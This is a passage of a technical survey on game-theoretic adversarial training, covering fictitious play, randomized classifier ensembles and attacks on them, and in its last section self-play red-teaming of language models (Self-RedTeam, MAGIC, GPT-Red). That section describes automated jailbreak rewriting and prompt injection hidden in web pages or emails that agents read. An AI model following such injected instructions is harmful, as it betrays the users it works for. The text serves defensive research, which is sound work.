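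The two methods behave differently when the trainer takes several steps against the same attack. Both push the weight of a non-robust feature down to zero. An updated attack then reverses direction as soon as the weight crosses zero and pushes the weight back, whereas a fixed attack keeps pushing in the same direction until the weight has the opposite sign.

This fits another result from the MNIST experiment. With one gradient step per round, alternating training was about as robust as the optimal method. Its accuracy under attack was about 10% lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20% lower with three, while the optimal method improved slightly with more steps.

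For neural networks, another theorem of Danskin's shows that if the loss is smooth and the worst perturbation is unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. So as long as PGD finds perturbations close to the worst, ordinary adversarial training is better described as gradient descent on the worst-case loss of a single network than as alternating best response. It can settle at a local minimum, which alternating best response often can't. Computing the attacks once and then training on them for several epochs is closer to alternating best response.

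Small steps also leave a trace of earlier attacks, since the current weights are the initial weights plus all past updates. But each old attack contributes only the gradient computed when it was used in training. In fictitious play, the defender would re-evaluate every old attack on each new network it considers.

### The advantage of moving second

Even if gradient descent finds the global minimum of the worst-case loss, this may not be the number that fictitious play approaches. When both players use pure strategies, whoever moves second has an advantage, and the value $v$ in mixed strategies lies in between:

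$$\max_\delta\min_f L(f,\delta)\;\le\;v\;\le\;\min_f\max_\delta L(f,\delta).$$

In the earlier example with points at −1, 0 and +1, a defender who commits to one of the two classifiers has an error rate of 1. An attacker who commits to one attack inflicts an error rate of only 1/2, and the value $v$ of the game is 3/4. Ordinary adversarial training aims at 1, because the attacker sees the network before choosing a perturbation, while fictitious play aims at $v$.

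Pinot and colleagues examine when these numbers differ. Suppose two classes have normal distributions centred at −1 and +1, both with standard deviation 1, and an attacker can move each point by 0.5. If the attacker pushes every point 0.5 towards the other class, the best boundary is still at 0, and the error rate rises from 16% to 31%. Neither player can improve, so this is a pure equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues consider it trivial because the attacker also moves points that cannot cross the boundary.

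Pinot and colleagues therefore penalize the attacker for perturbing points. The payoff becomes the error rate minus $\lambda$ times either the share of points moved or the average distance moved, with $\lambda$ now between 0 and 1. When the penalty depends on the share of points moved, the attacker moves only the points within 0.5 of the boundary, and moves them across it. This takes all the positive points out of the strip between 0 and 0.5 and brings negative points into it, so the defender does better by relabelling the strip as negative. The original attack is then no longer the best one. They prove that, for either penalty, no pair of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack is stable when the data cover the whole input space and each classifier is the sign of a continuous function.

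The inequality is therefore strict in their game, so an attack that has to work against an unknown classifier does less damage than one tailored to a known classifier. It also follows that after a classifier is trained to a full best response against one attack, a different attack is always optimal against it.

Their remedy resembles two rounds of fictitious play. It starts with any deterministic classifier, finds the best attack on it, and trains a new classifier as a best response to that attack. If the attacker is penalized $\lambda$ for each point attacked, using the old classifier with probability $\alpha$ and the new one otherwise strictly lowers the worst-case payoff whenever $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1$. An attack that fools only the new classifier gains at most $1-\alpha$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$, and the old attack now fools the defender only with probability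 $\alpha$. In a toy data set, the attacker could fool the best undefended classifier on 8 points, an adversarially trained one on 7, and an equal mixture on 6.5 on average.

The size of this advantage depends on the penalty $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\alpha$ must approach 1, and the theorem gives no improvement in the limit. Pinot and colleagues left open whether a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists.

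### Duality for randomised classifiers

Meunier and colleagues answered this question for an attacker who pays nothing. They describe an attack as a new data distribution, obtained by moving each point by at most $\varepsilon$, possibly at random, and keeping its label. This also covers continuous data distributions. Let $\mathcal A_\varepsilon$ be the set of these distributions and $\mu$ a distribution over network weights $\theta$. Their theorem is

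$$\inf_\mu\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon}\inf_\mu\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y).$$

The loss must be bounded and, for each network, upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that where it jumps, it takes the higher value. The error rate meets these conditions if the network's output is continuous and a tie counts as an error, so in that case the result covers the quantity that defenders care about.

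The proof relies on the expected loss being linear in both $\mu$ and $Q$ and on $\mathcal A_\varepsilon$ being convex and compact. It uses a minimax theorem of Ky Fan that needs compactness on only one side, so the equation has a maximum for the attacker but an infimum for the defender. An optimal attack always exists, but an optimal defence may not. For example, the defender may always be able to lower a bounded loss a little further by doubling the weights of the last layer. The defender can still get within any $\delta>0$ of the value. An optimal defence does exist if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights, meaning that it may jump down at a point but not up.

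For a finite list of $n$ classifiers an optimal mixture always exists, and Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that approaches it. In each round the attacker responds to the current mixture, and the defender moves the probabilities a small step towards the classifiers that did better against this attack. With losses between 0 and $M$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt n}{\sqrt T}$$

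of the optimum, where $\delta$ is now the error in the estimated losses. With ten classifiers, exact attacks and $M=1$, getting within 0.1 takes 4,000 rounds.

This defender also responds only to the latest attack, yet it reaches the mixed value. Its small steps change the probabilities instead of the weights of one network, and the expected loss is linear in those probabilities.

Finding the attacks takes the most computation. Even for an equal mixture of linear classifiers, finding the shift that fools the most of them is NP-hard, although each classifier alone has a simple formula for its best attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that testing mixtures with an adapted version of PGD overstated their robustness, and that under a stronger attack the mixtures were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks.

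### Why these results are compatible

Balcan and colleagues find a pure equilibrium in a different game from the one in which Pinot and colleagues prove that none exists. Meunier and colleagues also prove that if the loss is convex in the weights and the set of weights is convex, the min-max and max-min are equal for deterministic classifiers. Averaging the weights of a mixture then never increases the loss, so the defender has no reason to randomise. The hinge loss of a linear classifier and the penalty are both convex in the weights. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues also assumes a bounded loss, and the hinge loss may be unbounded, but Balcan and colleagues construct the equilibrium directly.

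Whether a pure equilibrium exists also depends on which classifiers the defender may use. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that one exists for the error rate with two classes when the defender may assign the labels to any regions of the input space and the attacker's perturbations are not penalized. In the example with three points, suppose the defender may also predict −1 everywhere, which gives an error rate of 1/2 whatever the attacker does. If the attacker moves the outer points to 0, all the data are at one point with equally many of each label, so no classifier can do better than 1/2. These two choices form a pure equilibrium. The extra classifier helps the defender more than mixing the original two, which only reduces the error rate to 3/4.

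| | Loss | Classifiers | Perturbations | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues | Hinge loss with penalty | Linear | Free | Pure |
| Pinot and colleagues | Error rate | Sign of any continuous function | Costly | No pure one |
| Pydi and Jog | Error rate | Any regions | Free | Pure |
| Meunier and colleagues | Bounded, including error rate | Any set of weights | Free | Mixed, at least approximately |

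Neural networks of a fixed size satisfy neither of the conditions that make randomisation unnecessary, because their loss is not convex in the weights and they cannot represent every region. A mixture may therefore do better than the best single network, but none of these theorems shows by how much. Meunier and colleagues point out that if the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors under attack, so randomising cannot help.

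### What to deploy

After $T$ rounds of fictitious play, the guarantee applies if the defender draws a classifier at random from all $T$ for each new input. Publishing one network drawn at random does not preserve the guarantee, because the attacker can then target that network. Even with a new draw each time, an attacker who can retry is more likely to succeed. A perturbation that fools a third of the classifiers succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%.

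A deterministic alternative is to run all the classifiers and average their outputs. Let $z_k(x+\delta)$ be the outputs of classifier $k$ and $p_k$ its probability in the mixture. If the loss $\ell$ is convex in the outputs, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\ell\Big(\sum_k p_k z_k(x+\delta),\,y\Big)\;\le\;\sum_k p_k\,\ell\big(z_k(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

for every input and every perturbation. The right-hand side is the expected loss of the random draw. The inequality survives maximising both sides over $\delta$ and averaging over the inputs, so the averaged classifier's worst-case loss is no higher than the mixture's. After fictitious play it is at most the value of the game plus the duality gap.

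Cross-entropy is convex both in the predicted probabilities and in the scores from which the network computes them, so averaging either one gives a loss no higher than the expected loss of a randomly drawn classifier. If two classifiers give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a random draw has an expected loss of 1.20, whereas the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Averaging 100 classifiers takes 100 evaluations per input instead of one. For networks saved during alternating best response, there is no guarantee on the expected loss of a random draw, so this inequality gives no guarantee for their average either.

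The argument fails for the error rate, which is not convex in the outputs. Suppose three equally likely classifiers face three attacks, each of which fools one classifier. A positive score means a classifier is right, and under each attack the two that are right score 1 while the fooled one scores −5. The average score is −1, so the averaged classifier is wrong under every attack, while a random draw is wrong only a third of the time. The hinge loss is 2 in both cases, which is consistent with Jensen's inequality.

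Averaging can also lower the error rate. In the three-point example, the two classifiers have scores $-x-\tfrac12$ and $x-\tfrac12$. Averaging these scores gives $-\tfrac12$ everywhere, which is the constant classifier with an error rate of $\tfrac12$.

A weaker guarantee does hold for the error rate of a vote. If a vote weighted by the $p_k$ gives the wrong label, classifiers with at least half the probability must be wrong. The vote's worst-case error rate is therefore at most twice that of the random draw. This bound is useful if the random draw's error rate is 5%, but not if it is 75%.

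*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates a result that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Minimising a worst-case convex loss therefore does not always minimise the worst-case error rate, even in the limit.

One can also fix the random draws in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. With high probability, a deterministic classifier built from on the order of $\log|\mathcal A|$ draws, where $\mathcal A$ is the perturbation set, has an adversarial loss close to that of the randomised classifier.

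Averaging the weights would be much cheaper, because it leaves only one network to run. For linear classifiers it is the same as averaging the outputs, so Jensen's inequality applies. For networks with hidden units it has no such guarantee. The network

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$$

has two hidden units with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1, and it computes $f(x)=x$. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function. Averaging the weights of the original and the swapped network makes every weight zero, so the result outputs 0 for every input, although both networks always give the sign of $x$ correctly.

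## Experiments with fictitious play and mixtures of image classifiers

In 2018 Pérolat and colleagues ran the most direct test of fictitious play as a defence, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their attacker applies the same perturbation to every image. The perturbation is either a pattern that shifts each pixel value by up to 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 24 on ImageNet, or a round patch pasted over each image at a random position and angle. The patch is 40% as wide as the image on CIFAR-100 and half as wide on ImageNet.

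In each round, the defender trains the network for 5,000 or 10,000 gradient steps, depending on the experiment. The attacker then takes 10,000 to 20,000 steps to find a new perturbation. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 steps with 256 images each amount to about 51 passes through the training set. On ImageNet, 5,000 steps are only about one pass, so the defender is much further from a best response.

### One network instead of a mixture

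Fictitious play ends with a random draw from all the classifiers trained so far. Pérolat and colleagues considered it impractical to store them all, so they trained a single network as a substitute. In round $i$ of fictitious play, the defender minimises the average loss over the datasets so far, $\mathcal L^i(f)=\frac1i\sum_{j<i}\mathcal L(f,D_j)$, where $D_0$ is the clean data, $D_j$ is the data with perturbation $j$ added, and $\mathcal L^0$ is the loss on the clean data. The substitute minimises the average of these averages:

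$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\mathcal L^i(f).$$

Early datasets appear in more of the averages and so get more weight. With $n=4$ the weights are as follows.

| | Clean data | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Single network | 62% | 22% | 12% | 5% |

The newest attack has weight $1/(n(n+1))$. By round 50 this is 0.04%, compared with 11% for the clean data. Fictitious play would give the newest attack and the clean data 2% each.

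The substitution is harmless in the earlier game with loss $(\theta-\delta)^2$, because the minimiser of the average of averages is the average of the defender's past choices, and the attacker's best response depends only on that average. But in the example with points at −1, 0 and +1, the single network must be one of the two classifiers, so the error rate is 1 instead of the mixture's 3/4. The attacker in this method also responds only to the current network, so only the defender uses earlier rounds, and Robinson's theorem does not apply.

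### Results on universal perturbations

Pérolat and colleagues compare their method with ordinary training on clean images and with adversarial training, in which half of each batch consists of images perturbed individually with PGD. They present the results as training curves. On CIFAR-10, their network was slightly less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network but more accurate than the adversarially trained one. It was the most accurate of the three under a universal perturbation, against which adversarial training gave no protection. For patches, they compare their method only with ordinary training, which did much worse under attack on ImageNet.

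The failure of adversarial training is surprising, because a network that resists perturbations chosen separately for each image also resists universal ones of the same size. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure to the large perturbations in their test. If the baseline was trained with the bound of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used, the test perturbation was twice as large as any used in training.

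A more useful baseline would have been a network trained in each round on only the newest universal perturbation, which would show whether also training on the older ones helps. Pérolat and colleagues rejected universal perturbations for the baseline because finding a new one for every batch would take too long, but finding one per round would have taken no longer than their own method.

They evaluate each network on the newest perturbation, which it has not trained on. This is a fair test in that the attacker has just optimised the perturbation against that network. But the test uses only one attack from one search, and a better search might find a more damaging one.

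They do not report the duality gap, but one result suggests that it may be small: on CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images. If the attacker leaves the images unchanged, the defender's error rate is at least the lowest that any classifier can achieve on clean images. If a single network's worst-case error rate is close to that minimum, the network and the unperturbed data are nearly in equilibrium, and the defender has little to gain from a mixture. This argument assumes that the attack was nearly the strongest possible and that the network was nearly as accurate as possible on clean images.

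### Training several networks together

Mixtures seem more promising against attackers who choose a separate perturbation for each image. Meunier and colleagues proved that this game has a value in mixed strategies. They first tested mixing on a spread-out version of the three-point example, in which one class forms a cloud around the origin and the other forms two clouds centred 3 units to either side. They drew ten linear classifiers at random and optimised only the probabilities of using each. The best mixture had a lower worst-case error rate than the best single classifier when the attacker could move points by more than 2 units.

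The CIFAR-10 experiments use mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks. At each training step, the attacker runs 10 steps of PGD against the whole mixture, and the trainer takes one gradient step on a randomly chosen network. The trainer also updates the mixture's probabilities from time to time. With a single network, this is ordinary adversarial training.

Meunier and colleagues tested the result with AutoPGD, a stronger form of PGD, which they adapted to mixtures and ran for 100 steps with five restarts. The mixtures beat the single network by more than one percentage point. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as training one network, and training a mixture of four took twelve times as long. Meunier and colleagues reported the better of two runs for each size and wrote that the computation required made it hard to draw precise conclusions.

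Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, could not reproduce the gain on CIFAR-10. In their tests, mixtures of two, three and four networks trained with Meunier and colleagues' method each had 47.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.6% for one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the mixture of four improved on the single network, with 24.2% against 23.2%.

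Their own method, Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), is closer to fictitious play. The attacker uses the logit response to the average of all past mixtures, which extends Perkins and Leslie's procedure from choosing one number to choosing a whole image. The attacker samples from this response by running PGD with added noise. The defender takes a gradient step on every network and updates the networks' probabilities with multiplicative weights.

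| Accuracy under attack | One network | FRAT, 2 networks | FRAT, 3 networks | FRAT, 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.6% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.2% | 23.9% | 24.9% | 25.5% |

With four networks, accuracy on clean images also rose slightly, from 80.6% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10.

However, these experiments leave out the memory of past play that the name fictitious play refers to. To save computation, the method has the attacker respond to a window of recent mixtures, and Xie and colleagues set this window to one mixture on CIFAR. The attacker therefore responded only to the current mixture, as in Meunier and colleagues' method. The two methods then differ only in the noise, which was tiny, and in how the defender updates the networks and their probabilities.

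Xie and colleagues also prove that a continuous-time version of FRAT shrinks the duality gap at a rate of $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the defender starts with a distribution covering the entire space of network weights, which a mixture of four networks cannot do. The theorem also requires gradient steps so small, of order $1/T^2$, that no network moves by more than order $1/T$ in the whole run. In effect, the defender finds good networks by raising the probability of those present at the start, and hardly trains them.

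Their own synthetic experiment shows that this works poorly with a small sample. They used the same point clouds as Meunier and colleagues and compared FRAT with methods that only adjust the probabilities of 20 randomly chosen linear classifiers. Those methods did much worse than FRAT, and their results varied a lot between runs, even though each classifier has only three parameters.

### Attacks designed for mixtures

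The measured accuracy of a mixture depends heavily on the attack. The usual adaptation of PGD follows the gradient of the expected loss over the random draw of a classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this can fail even for linear classifiers.

Suppose the attacker may move a point from the origin by a distance of up to 1. The first classifier fails if the point moves more than 0.8 to the right, and the second fails if it moves more than 0.8 upwards. The defender picks each classifier with probability 1/2. Moving straight right fools the first classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time. The gradients at the origin are equal in both directions, so PGD starting there moves diagonally. It ends about 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, where both classifiers are still correct.

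More steps would not help, because the diagonal move maximises the smooth expected loss even though it does not raise the error rate. If the classifiers' scores are $0.8-x$ and $0.8-y$, the expected cross-entropy is 0.65 for the diagonal move and 0.58 for the move to the right.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adjusts the current perturbation to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for mixtures of binary linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds an allowed perturbation that fools at least one classifier whenever such a perturbation exists.

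They first used ARC on the two-network mixtures of Pinot and colleagues, which pair an adversarially trained network with a second one that learns from attacks on the first. On CIFAR-10, with pixel shifts of up to 8, a mixture of two small ResNet-20 networks had an accuracy of 61.1% under adapted PGD and 40.7% under ARC, compared with 45.7% for the first network alone. Across five architectures, the mixtures were 9 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the first network under adapted PGD, but 3 to 6 points less accurate under ARC. Giving adapted PGD ten random restarts made it slightly weaker, since it then chose the perturbation with the highest expected loss.

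Another test used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Perturbations designed for one network fooled it on every image, but each of the other two still classified about 87% of the perturbed images correctly. If the attacker could do no better than target one network, an equal mixture of the three would have an accuracy of about 58%. ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so perturbations that fool several of the networks at once must exist for most images. A payoff matrix that includes only attacks on individual networks may therefore omit the strongest attacks, and running fictitious play on it could produce a mixture that looks much safer than it is.

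### When mixing helps

In a follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when two classifiers are better than one. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their worst-case error rates, and let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no perturbation that fools both. Mixing helps if and only if

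$$p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|,$$

and the best mixture then uses each classifier half the time and has an error rate of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-p)$. In the three-point example, both error rates are 1 and $p$ is 1/2, which gives the familiar 3/4.

This explains why Pinot and colleagues' mixture failed. A network trained only on fixed perturbations has no protection against new ones, so $\eta_2$ is 1. For the ResNet-20 mixture, $\eta_1$ is about 0.54, and $p$ would have to exceed 0.46. So at least 84% of the images on which the attacker can fool the first network would need to have no perturbation that fools both networks. But perturbations that fool one network often fool another.

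Short runs of fictitious play have the same problem, because each new classifier responds to earlier attacks. If only the first of $M$ classifiers has any robustness, the error rate of a mixture is at least the smaller of $\eta_1$ and $1/M$. With $\eta_1=0.2$, a mixture needs more than five classifiers before it can have a lower error rate than the first classifier alone. Pinot and colleagues describe an extension to more than two classifiers, but each new network still trains on fixed perturbations, now aimed at the previous mixture.

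Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, adds networks to a mixture one at a time and repeatedly recomputes the best probabilities for the mixture. This resembles the double oracle algorithm, except that the attacker keeps no list of earlier perturbations. The attacker targets a mixture that includes the new network, so the new network also learns to resist attacks on itself.

With five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE raised accuracy under ARC from 42.0% to 47.4%. It also improved two larger architectures by 3 to 4 percentage points. Most of the improvement seems to come from using several networks rather than from training them in response to one another. Dbouk and Shanbhag also mixed five networks that had each gone through ordinary adversarial training from different random starting weights, and this mixture reached 45.8%. Over three architectures and two datasets, BARRE beat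 such mixtures by only 0.2 to 1.8 points.

In theory, mixing five equally robust networks with no weaknesses in common could cut the error rate from 58% to 11.6%, but BARRE's error rate was still 52.6%. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* and *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* look for more general conditions under which randomising helps. The second paper identifies three structural conditions on the data for problems with more than two classes.

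Averaging the networks' outputs was about as robust as drawing one network at random. Four ResNet-18 networks trained for averaging by an earlier method, MRBoost, were 52.15% accurate under attack, and four trained by BARRE for random drawing were 52.13% accurate. The random draw takes a quarter of the computation per image.

The table compares mixtures on CIFAR-10. The single-network figures differ because the architectures and training runs differ.

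| Mixture | Networks | Attack | One network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Pinot and colleagues | 2 | Adapted PGD | 45.7% | 61.1% |
| The same mixture | 2 | ARC | 45.7% | 40.7% |
| Method of Meunier and colleagues, rerun | 4 | Adapted AutoPGD | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| FRAT | 4 | Adapted AutoPGD | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| Independent networks | 5 | ARC | 42.0% | 45.8% |
| BARRE | 5 | ARC | 42.0% | 47.4% |

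Xie and colleagues did not test FRAT with ARC, so FRAT's gain of 1.8 points is less certain than BARRE's. Even accuracies measured with ARC may overstate robustness. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) defines two properties that an attack on a mixture should have and shows that no existing attack has both. All the accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits, and a stronger attack could further reduce the mixtures' advantage.

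### Measuring convergence

None of these neural network experiments measures the duality gap. Accuracy under attack estimates only one of its two terms, the damage that the best attack does to the mixture. To estimate the other, a developer would have to save the perturbations and train a new network on them. Xie and colleagues choose not to save them because a defender needs only the classifiers.

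The gains in robustness are also weak evidence of convergence. A mixture of five networks can be more robust than one and still be far from the best mixture over all networks. If accuracy stops improving as the mixture grows, the players may be near equilibrium, or the training may no longer be finding useful new networks. Other uses of these algorithms can have a similar problem. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies the double oracle algorithm to the protection of natural resources and stops after a fixed number of iterations to limit the running time, whether or not the players have converged.

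The gap would be easiest to measure with universal perturbations, since each one needs only as much memory as a single image. The developer would also have to keep the networks from every round, which Pérolat and colleagues avoided. Storage is no longer much of an obstacle, since fifty ResNet-50 networks, with about 25 million weights each, take up around 5 gigabytes. The larger obstacle is the computation needed to run each attack against all fifty.

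The game can sometimes be solved exactly for a short, fixed list of classifiers. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) ask whether a randomised attack exists that causes at least a given expected loss against every classifier on the list. The largest loss for which such an attack exists is the value of the game between the attacker and that list. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, but their prototype verified several ensembles of neural-network image classifiers. Knowing the value would show how close a mixture is to the best mixture of the same networks, but not whether training another network would lower the value.

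## Red-teaming language models by self-play

A language model can fail on a prompt that nobody tried during its training. Red-teaming by self-play trains an attacker to find such prompts while a defender learns to withstand them. The attacker chooses words rather than the pixel changes used in attacks on images.

### Strings, sampling and a learned judge

Robinson's theorem covers prompts and responses of limited length, since there are finitely many. Danskin's theorem doesn't help at the level of strings, because similar strings can have very different payoffs. Deleting "not" from a prompt removes only three letters but may reverse its meaning, so a short list of representative prompts cannot replace the full set of $10^{100}$ prompts.

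The situation is better if we treat the weights of the two models as the actions. Let an attacker with weights $\phi$ write prompt $x$ with probability $\rho_\phi(x)$, let a defender with weights $\theta$ give response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score. The expected score is

$$u(\phi,\theta)=\sum_x \rho_\phi(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

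The output probabilities change continuously with the weights, so the expected score does too, even if the judge only labels outputs safe or unsafe. With bounded weights, Danskin's theorem covers this game, so fictitious play with exact best responses would converge to the game's value. The theorem does not cover a language model that always outputs the most likely next word instead of sampling, because its score can jump when the weights change slightly.

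Developers cannot compute exact best responses, so they use reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of candidates, the judge scores them, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. When every attack in a group fails, the scores contain no information about how to succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, about 92% of groups of eight have no success at all. An attacker can therefore stop improving long before the defender is safe, and its error in approximating the best response need not shrink over time.

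The judge is usually another language model, and both players learn to get favorable verdicts from it, even when those verdicts are wrong. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that the type of judge made a large difference. Their defender gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public test set, with a judge that compared two responses, and to 30.8% with a judge that scored each response separately.

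### Safety at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt. In their idealised game, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores 0. Suppose the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. The attacker could get a score of −1 by sending that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score must already be −1. But the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts equilibrium.

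The proof treats the response to each prompt as fixed. If the defender samples its responses, the same argument shows only that its expected score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that answers some prompt harmfully 40% of the time and scores 1 otherwise has an expected score of 0.2 on that prompt. If the attacker already has another prompt on which the defender's expected score is 0, it gains nothing by switching, and the two can be at equilibrium.

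*MAGIC* closes this loophole with a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has some response that scores at least 0, a defender that maximises its score never scores below 0. The proof doesn't involve the attacker, and it takes only one line because the definition already contains most of the conclusion.

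Paulus and colleagues likewise observe that the defender's best policy does not depend on the attacker when the defender can choose its response to each prompt independently. The attacker matters in practice because the defender can train on only a tiny fraction of all prompts, and the attacker chooses which ones.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say so about theirs. Their test results show that their models did not reach one. After training, their largest model still gave harmful responses to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak. If a defender reliably fails on even one prompt, the best attack brings its score down to −1, while refusing everything would guarantee 0, so the duality gap in the idealised game is at least 1, out of a possible 2.

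### Training against the latest opponent

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one network plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it without changing its intent. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged. The defender loses points for harmful responses and also for refusing benign requests, so refusing everything is no longer a good strategy. In each update, the current network plays only against itself, not against earlier versions.

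*MAGIC* uses separate networks for the two players, on the grounds that their opposite goals would produce conflicting updates to shared weights. The attacker first trains on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks. Training then follows alternating best response with approximate responses, freezing one player while the other learns.

*MAGIC* compares the two systems on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The first two columns show how often adversarial prompts drew a harmful response, and the third shows how often the model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous.

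| | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.5% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 25.5% | 44.2% | 90.4% |
| MAGIC | 2.3% | 19.8% | 94.5% |

This comparison used the same judge that MAGIC was trained with, while Self-RedTeam was trained with a different one. MAGIC's advantage was smaller in another test that used GPT-4o as the judge and attack methods that neither system had trained on. The most successful of these methods worked on 75.0% of requests against the original model, 66.9% against Self-RedTeam and 54.7% against MAGIC.

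The evidence that the attacker needs to keep learning is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found a harmful response rate on WildJailbreak of 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with a fixed set of attacks. Paulus and colleagues found a similar benefit, with rates of 8.5% with a learning attacker and 16.6% with a fixed one. In *MAGIC*, however, the defender trained with a fixed attacker gave fewer harmful responses than the one trained with a learning attacker (12.7% compared with 19.8%), but it also answered fewer harmless questions (81.2% compared with 94.5%).

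### Why one defender was not enough

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained an attacker of the same name against several defenders at once. They focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red may edit one such item and test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It scores if the defender carries out the hidden instruction, and the defender scores if it ignores the instruction and finishes its original task.

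In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an attacker against a frozen defender. That attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% under self-play.

This narrowness is expected, because a best response can always be a single attack, even against a mixture of defenders. Adding defenders would not by itself produce variety. GPT-Red benefits from variety because it can query its opponent before choosing an attack. Its strategy is a rule that selects an attack based on how the defender behaves. When an early version trained against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. An attacker that can query its opponent also weakens the case for randomising over defenders, because it can learn which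 one it faces.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues also tested later attackers against earlier and later versions of the defender. The later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost all versions. In a game like matching pennies, a newer action has no such advantage over an older one. The result suggests that the attacker made general progress instead of cycling through strategies, at least on the one type of task they tested.

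OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, a production model. For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. On direct prompt injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, robustness was 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1 and 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not account for all of the improvement.

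GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, but a new attacker trained against that model might do better.

### Keeping past opponents

Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver introduced fictitious self-play in 2015 to extend fictitious play to learned strategies. Each player uses reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to the opponent's average strategy, and supervised learning to train a model that imitates its own average strategy. This method suits language models because a single model that samples its output can in principle represent the average of many earlier models. If an attacker imitated all past attackers equally well, the developer would not need to store them.

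Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, store the past models instead. As *COvolve* (2026) describes it, the developer plays every stored model of one player against every stored model of the other and records the results in a payoff matrix. A solver uses the matrix to choose a mixture of the stored models, and the opponent trains a new model against that mixture. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes PSRO as generalising the double oracle algorithm. Different ways of choosing the mixture give methods from earlier sections.

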